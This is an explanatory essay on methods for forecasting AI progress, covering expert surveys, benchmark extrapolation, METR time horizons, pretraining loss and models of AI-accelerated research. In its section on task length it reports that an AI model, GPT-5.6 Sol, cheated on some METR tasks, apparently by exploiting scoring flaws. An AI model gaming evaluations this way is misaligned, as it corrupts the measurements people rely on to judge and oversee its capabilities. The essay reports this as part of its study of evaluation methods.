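Some LEAP questions are about the panel's own future opinions. Nobody can directly measure whether AI progress by 2030 has been "slow", "moderate" or "rapid", but the institute can ask its panel at the end of 2030 and count the answers. In an early wave, it described a scenario for each speed and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose "rapid".

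The average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of that scenario. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the pseudonymous blogger titotal, objected that nobody had been giving a probability. The institute then changed the wording in its report and its post, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

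For example, suppose two experts both answer 23%. Ana is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Ana sees almost no chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid, while Ben sees a 23% chance. The average answer therefore can't be converted into a probability without knowing how many experts think like each of them.

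Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a December 2025 summary of the panel's findings, still has the uncorrected "23% chance". Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's post on Wave 5 of LEAP made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI forecasting than the full report did. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

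The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on the panel's future opinions, but it avoids this mistake. More than half of the panel will either agree or not, so an 80% answer is a real probability. However, the date is a forecast of when the panel will recognize AGI. If AGI came in 2040 and skeptics on the panel took three years to accept it, the right answer would be 2043. A panel that applied the definition loosely could also agree too early. The criteria are fairly specific, so neither effect is likely to shift the date by decades.

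### The dates from company leaders

Wladawsky-Berger contrasts the panel's forecasts with much earlier ones from the leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Anthropic's prediction of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 falls within that range. The year 2026 is almost over, and whether anyone has reached human-level AI depends on how the term is defined. Huang would say that someone has, but current systems would not meet the panel's criteria.

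The best reason to take these leaders seriously is that they see results before anyone else. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI had an internal model stronger than the one it had just released. Leaders also know how much computing power they have ordered and which research ideas are working. An economist at a think tank has to infer all of this from public announcements.

But company leaders see new results only months before the panel's experts do, since companies release most of their advances fairly soon, and the two groups' forecasts differ by about two decades. If secret results were the main reason the leaders expect human-level AI by 2029, the panel should keep moving sharply toward their dates as those results come out. It has moved in that direction, but slowly. The larger disagreement is probably about how to interpret public evidence, such as whether success at programming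 will soon carry over to law, management and teaching, and running an AI company gives less of an advantage on that question.

Leaders also have reasons to name early dates. A company that expects to transform the economy within three years can raise more money and hire better researchers than one that expects to take thirty. Even honest leaders' dates can be biased, because people who think AGI is near are the most likely to start an AI company or stay at one. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar but milder concern about expert surveys, which may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

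Commercial interest can't fully explain the leaders' dates, though. Lifland and colleagues have no AI model to sell, and they also expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027. Their forecast is a useful check on those dates because they lack most of the leaders' incentives.

The leaders' short-term predictions have a mixed record at best. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as a miss, along with predictions for 2025 by Amodei and Altman. The site is anonymous and had settled only five forecasts by September 2026. It also chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely than most to be wrong.

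The surveys cover hundreds or thousands of people, few of whom have much to gain from any particular date, and they show disagreement that can't be seen in a single leader's statement. But the largest survey described here with published dates is more than three years old. Researchers' 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years in the 14 months before that survey, so its 2047 figure is a poor guide to what the same people would say in December 2026. The survey is more useful for measuring how question wording affects the answers, an effect that has persisted through three rounds.

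LEAP's answers are only seven months old, and its definition is much clearer than "human-level AI". For AGI in that strict sense, its dates deserve more weight than a chief executive's. They deserve less weight for progress in programming over the next year or two, because people inside the companies have seen more and the panel's forecasts already looked cautious before the survey closed. Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it can also test the leaders' position fairly directly. If human-level AI is due by 2029, the panel's median of 2050 should move many years earlier the next time the institute asks.

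## Extending measured progress into the future

Forecasters can extend a trend in measured scores instead of surveying opinion. This method also depends on judgment, because the forecaster has to choose what to measure, which curve to fit and which years to include. Each choice can move the predicted date by months or years.

### One test at a time

If the best AI system scored 10% on a test last year and 20% this year, adding 10 points a year would give 100% eight years from now and an impossible 110% the year after. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so Epoch AI models them with an S-shaped curve. When AI is much too weak for a test, an improvement lets it answer only a few more questions. When its ability is close to what typical questions require, an improvement of the same size adds many correct answers. Near the top, the score rises slowly again because only the hardest questions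 are left.

Log-odds turn this S-shape into a straight line. The odds for a score p are p/(1 − p), the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The odds have grown by a factor of 2.25, so the log-odds have risen by about 0.81. If the log-odds rise by the same amount every year, next year's odds are 2.25 × 1/4, or 9 to 16, which is a score of 36%.

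| | Straight line | Equal steps in log-odds | Equal steps, 10% of questions faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| This year | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| In 1 year | 30% | 36% | 36% |
| In 2 years | 40% | 56% | 54% |
| In 3 years | 50% | 74% | 70% |
| In 4 years | 60% | 86% | 80% |
| In 5 years | 70% | 94% | 85% |

AI would pass a human baseline of 90% in about four and a half years if the log-odds of its score rise at a constant rate, and in seven years if the score itself rises at a constant rate.

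The difference is greater when scores are very low. Todd admits missing in early forecasts that a rise from 2% to 4% is about the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. If AI went from 2% to 4% in a year, a straight line would need another 23 years to reach 50%, while equal steps in log-odds would need about four and a half. But low scores are also the noisiest. On a test with 100 questions, one lucky answer can raise a score from 3% to 4%. If the second score had been 3%, the log-odds method would have given more than eight years.

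The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of the questions have a wrong answer in the key, so the S-curve levels off at 90%. A forecaster who doesn't know about the faulty questions will expect AI to pass 95% in a little over five years, but it never will. AI progress will also seem to slow down, although the system is improving as fast as before.

The remedy is to estimate the real floor and ceiling and rescale the scores between them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code. The paper subtracts the floor, which is the score that guessing would earn, then divides by the difference between the highest achievable score and the floor. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 50%.

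On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, extrapolating in log-odds came closer than a straight line but was still far too low. The best score was 0.5% in March 2026 and 7.8% in early July. Extending those two scores by two months gives about 12% on a straight line and 30% in log-odds, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up in September. Two points are too few for a reliable trend, and scores on a test this new may rise quickly once companies start working on it.

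### Many tests on one scale

After a test saturates, its curve has nowhere left to go. A capability index gets around this by combining many tests into one number, so that a trend can continue as new tests replace old ones. In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* connects them with a logistic curve, the standard S-curve of statistics:

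expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability (C) equals a test's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The log-odds of its expected score are α(C − D), where α is the test's slope, so each extra point of ability raises the log-odds by α. If ability grows steadily, the log-odds on every test therefore rise at a constant rate, which is faster for tests with steeper slopes.

Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

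| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points of ability needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

A steep test separates models of similar ability well, but only within a narrow range. A shallow one stays useful for longer.

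A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using the models' release dates or the amount of computing that went into them. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 165 is not 10% more able than one at 150. As with chess ratings, there is no maximum.

Models that have taken both an old and a new test make it possible to place the two tests on the same scale. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1, the old one has a difficulty of 120, and a model scores 90% on it. By the formula, the model's ability is 142. If the same model scores 20% on the new test, the new test's difficulty is about 156. A later model that scores 60% on the new test then has an ability of 160 and should score about 98% on the old one. The new test can distinguish this later model from a slightly weaker one,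 which the old test could hardly do.

This chain assumes that one kind of ability explains the scores on both tests. If the new test depends on something else, such as reading images, and the first model was bad at it, the computer will overestimate the test's difficulty and therefore the ability of later models that read images well. A real index reduces this risk by using many models and tests, but it can't remove a bias that they share. If most new benchmarks are about programming and mathematics, the index will increasingly measure those skills. Epoch AI also warns that a specialized model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field.

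According to Epoch AI, the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it advises caution about estimates from before 2023. At 15 points a year, AI takes less than eleven months to go from 20% to 80% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI, down from about 20 months at the old pace. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

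In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether this acceleration was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than asking which curve fits all the data best, because a flexible curve can fit past data very well and still forecast badly. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the progress best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact rate.

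Only WeirdML V2 showed no sign of acceleration. It gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained models much for those conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models to compare against. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Those fields are ideal for reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically, so progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

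The faster trend may also combine separate speed-ups at different companies. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist broke down the ECI by company in a late-2026 post in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). On this reading, the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. That fits METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If each company gets one such boost from learning to do large-scale reinforcement learning, a forecaster should extend the new pace but shouldn't expect it to keep doubling.

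The ECI rates models, not people, so a forecaster needs a particular test to turn the index's trend into a date for a superhuman score. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI score of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Suppose a new test has a difficulty of 180 and a slope of 0.1, and experts score 90% on it. To match them, AI needs an ability of 202, which is 28 points above the record. If the record rises by 15 points a year, AI will reach 202 in the autumn of 2028. At 8 points a year, it will do so in the spring of 2030.

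### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon measures progress in working time, which is easier to picture than an index number. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking the task.

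An AI system then makes six attempts at every task. METR looks for attempts that cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human working time, h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and β is the steepness of the curve. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the system has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 32-hour task. Its 50% time horizon is eight hours and its 80% time horizon is two hours.

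On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. When METR plots the horizons of successive record-setting models on this scale, they fall close to a straight line, which means the horizon doubles at roughly regular intervals.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. An employee who knows the code would often need much less time.

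A time horizon measures which tasks AI can do with a given reliability. People also fail at some of these tasks, and METR leaves their failed attempts out of its timings, so a time horizon does not measure whether AI is superhuman.

The 50% horizon has grown from minutes to hours in three years. The figures for the first four models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the figure for the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

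| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

At 80% reliability the horizons are much shorter. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on May 8, 2026, had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A full day's work of eight hours is 2.58 times as long, or 1.37 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, METR's original estimate, it will reach eight hours 9.6 months later, in late February 2027. If it doubles every four months, close to the trend since 2023, it will reach eight hours after 5.5 months, in late October 2026. Both dates are well before 2030, the median that experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute that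 spring.

This calculation starts from one record-setting model, Mythos Preview, whose measured horizon may be high partly by chance. If its true horizon were half the measured one, each date would be one doubling time later. Starting from the fitted line avoids depending on a single model.

METR's next test could not show which doubling time was right. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if the attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Extending Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon from February to late June gives 19 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 27 hours with a four-month one. The three results range widely enough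 to fit either.

METR's newest measurements, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, date from November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. It is less clear whether AI had reached eight hours at 80% on the October schedule. In late October, Todd thought that a forecast of six hours by the end of the year, with a range of about five to nine, seemed on track. Extrapolating from the Mythos Preview result gives 6.7 hours by the end of the year with a seven-month doubling time and 12 hours with a four-month one. Todd's impression fits the slower pace better, but it is one forecaster's view and not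 a measurement.

### How well models predict text

Benchmarks and time horizons measure finished AI systems. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki), which OpenAI published on November 22, 2026, instead covers pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. It uses the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the model's average prediction error on text that was not in its training data.

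Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a language model's loss. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. If a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the two values are 0.69 and 2.08, and the loss is 1.39. The perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which here is 4, so the model was as uncertain on average as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

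OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the public models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year before the change and at a rate of 17% a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between four and ten times.

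This doesn't mean that AI will pass tests seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, accounted for much of the difference. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone who had extended the loss trend in 2025 would have expected far too little progress on tests.

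In 2026, by contrast, the loss fell sharply, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching acceleration. METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this on December 5, according to Techkoll. Models also differ in how well they use a long answer or a long chain of reasoning, and gains in that skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly moves. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from that skill until 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, the scores could have risen steadily throughout.

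The fall in the loss may also have a less dramatic explanation. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem around March 2026, so two years of ordinary research took effect at once. In that case the new slope reflects OpenAI catching up, and extending it for several years would be a mistake. Nine months of data can't rule this out. The philosopher Toby Ord raised another worry, that the bend is an artifact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

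On December 4, Anthropic published its own loss curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll's account of METR's analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The pattern is what we would expect from gw's explanation, though the two companies used different texts, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

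### What moves the dates

METR's January 2026 update showed how much a trend can depend on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the trend became steeper:

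| Models included in the trend | Doubling time with the old 170 tasks | Doubling time with the new 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the three oldest models, so the first row uses their old results in both columns. METR says that the new collection is better and that the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, which slightly changes the measured trend. That is reasonable, but some of the apparent speed of AI progress therefore depends on which tasks METR happened to have.

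Errors in the human timings affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data in November, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failures raised them by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double but the doubling time stays the same. A bias that grows with task length would change the doubling time. METR may have introduced such a bias by giving its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

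Even a factor of 2.3 would move the date for eight-hour tasks by only 1.2 doublings, about five months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one. A strength of extending an exponential trend is that large errors in the level cause fairly small errors in the date, as long as the rate is right.

Differences between fields are larger. METR found that time horizons also grow exponentially outside software, at similar rates, but that their lengths vary widely between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundredth of its horizon in software, it is 6.6 doublings behind. If that field progresses as fast as software, the delay is a little over two years with a four-month doubling time and almost four years with a seven-month one.

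Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. METR found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer runs a set of checks. In one comparison listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. The November update includes some tasks that need judgment, and models did poorly on them, according to Newsroom America. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A trend based on automatically scored tasks may therefore accurately predict when AI will pass a programming test but give much too early a date for when it will replace a programmer.

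A shortage of long tasks made the newest results the least reliable. In January, 31 of the 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Five tasks would take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR responded with longer tasks in the November update, but these are slow to check, since timing an expert once on a 40-hour task takes a full working week.

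The choice of trend matters more the further ahead a forecaster looks. For AI to complete tasks that take a person a month (about 167 working hours) with 80% reliability, the task length it can handle must double 5.75 times from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours. With METR's current tasks as of January, the trend from 2024 gives a date of October 2027, the trend from 2023 gives May 2028, and the trend from 2019 gives June 2029. Changing only the first year included in the trend therefore moves the date by up to 20 months.

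METR argues for an exponential curve because it fit the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects a curve that levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve looks exponential anyway, so the data can't show where the ceiling is. This argument doesn't settle which exponential to use, but Epoch AI's comparison, which includes later models, favors the faster line for reasoning models.

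Forecasters who compromised between the old and new trends underestimated progress at first. In January 2026, Cotra estimated that the old trend would reach a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the faster trend was real. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Todd's early forecasts were also often halfway between the two trends, but progress followed the faster one.

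The best argument for expecting a return to the slower pace is that companies can't keep raising the share of their computing that goes to reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company that uses 1% of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without buying more chips. At 50%, it can only double the amount, and after that reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the company's total computing power. The slowdown had not appeared in the ECI by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2's record was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

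## Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

Extending a trend assumes that the recent pace will continue. Some forecasters expect a faster pace because AI systems now do part of the work of building better ones. If a new model helps researchers write code and run more experiments, the next model arrives sooner and helps them even more. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

Progress may not accelerate even if AI speeds up AI research, because improvements also tend to get harder to find. Suppose the first generation of a model takes 12 months to build, and each generation makes research 50% faster. If each generation also needs 20% more work than the last, the second takes 12 × 1.2/1.5 = 9.6 months, the third 7.7 and the fourth 6.1. If each needs 80% more work, the second takes 14.4 months and the third 17.3, so progress slows even though AI helps more each time. These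 forecasts therefore depend on how much AI speeds up research and how quickly improvements get harder to find, and nobody knows either number well.

### From automated coding to automated research

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, made the loop widely known. In its scenario, AI automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence within a year. A reader who considers the scenario aggressive but plausible reconstructed the argument in a comment on the newsletter Interconnects. Once superhuman AI coders exist, people working without AI might need about five more years to automate the rest of AI research. If the coders' help made research five times as fast, that work would take one year.

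The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since built a computer model with these milestones:

| Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
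| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work |

The model measures progress in "effective compute", which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles. Finding better algorithms takes research labor, from people or AI, and computing power for experiments. Automating the coding increases the labor, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill the forecasters call research taste. It matters more as AI does more of the coding, because a company with unlimited programmers would still have a limited number of chips for experiments.

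Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added another delay. A better algorithm doesn't affect research until the company has trained a new model with it, which makes a very sudden takeoff less likely.

To date the first milestone, the forecasters originally used METR's time horizons. They now also use AI companies' revenue and, as their preferred method, coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the AC milestone:

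5 months × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028, but the date depends heavily on the starting value. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. An uplift of 1.04, the low end of what METR measured in a study of software developers, would push it back to spring 2030. That figure is probably an underestimate. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the study missed work that AI helps with most.

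The three methods gave similar dates for AC, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But revenue can accelerate for reasons unrelated to the loop. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

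### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had little direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up research inside an AI company. The best evidence now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, and did not test the unreleased models itself.

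The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score described earlier. METR found that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR considered most of these assumptions to fit about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks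 than other companies' models.

Anthropic's Mythos models, which first appeared in April 2026, were a large step up, and if only public models are counted, that one jump could explain the whole rise. METR also included unreleased internal models, dating each from the day most employees could use it, and these extra points make a single jump less plausible. A combination of a jump and faster progress is still possible. The pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well.

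Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026.

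The researchers METR interviewed gave more than one cause. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life". At this stage, AI is helping people do research much faster, but people still direct the work.

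Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers cannot see key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

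The 80% figure is the hardest to check, because the redactions hide METR's reasons for it. Outsiders can at least compare the 1.9 figure with public scores. METR controlled its own conclusions, which makes the study more credible, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. But METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

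At least once, Anthropic's public wording was more definite than its private analysis. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate of the speedup just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

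### What a doubling implies about researchers

The forecasts need the part of the acceleration that comes from AI. A speed-up of 1.9 is 0.9 more than the old pace. AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, so AI alone would give a pace of 1.72, which the forecasters round to 1.7. Dividing the speed-up by multiplication instead gives almost the same answer (1.9^0.8 ≈ 1.67). The inputs matter more than the method:

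| Measured speed-up | Due to AI, if its share is 80% | Due to AI, if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative estimate) | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | 2.44 | 1.90 |

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The 1.4 estimate would hardly have surprised him, but 1.9 is far above his range.

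Doubling the pace of AI progress requires more than doubling the speed of researchers, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms, and faster research speeds up only the algorithms. If half of the earlier progress came from algorithms, they must now improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If two thirds did, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

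Better algorithms in turn need both labor and experiments. A simple formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, treats the two inputs as equally important:

rate of algorithmic progress = constant × √labor × √experimental compute

If experimental compute stays on its old trend, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months, maintaining the pace takes even more labor. Cotra roughly estimates that it takes ten times as much. This means every researcher getting ten days of work done in one, which is much more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. Because progress speeds up by less than labor increases, Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress far more impressive than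 making staff 1.7 times as productive.

### The update of November 10

Five days after METR published its study, Lifland and colleagues released new forecasts. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given a chance of less than 4% to AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. That speed-up was also five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. They used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive:

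| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, converted into skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how many research tasks AI does at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The extra research speed that comes with each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
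| Tom Davidson's toy model | A small model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
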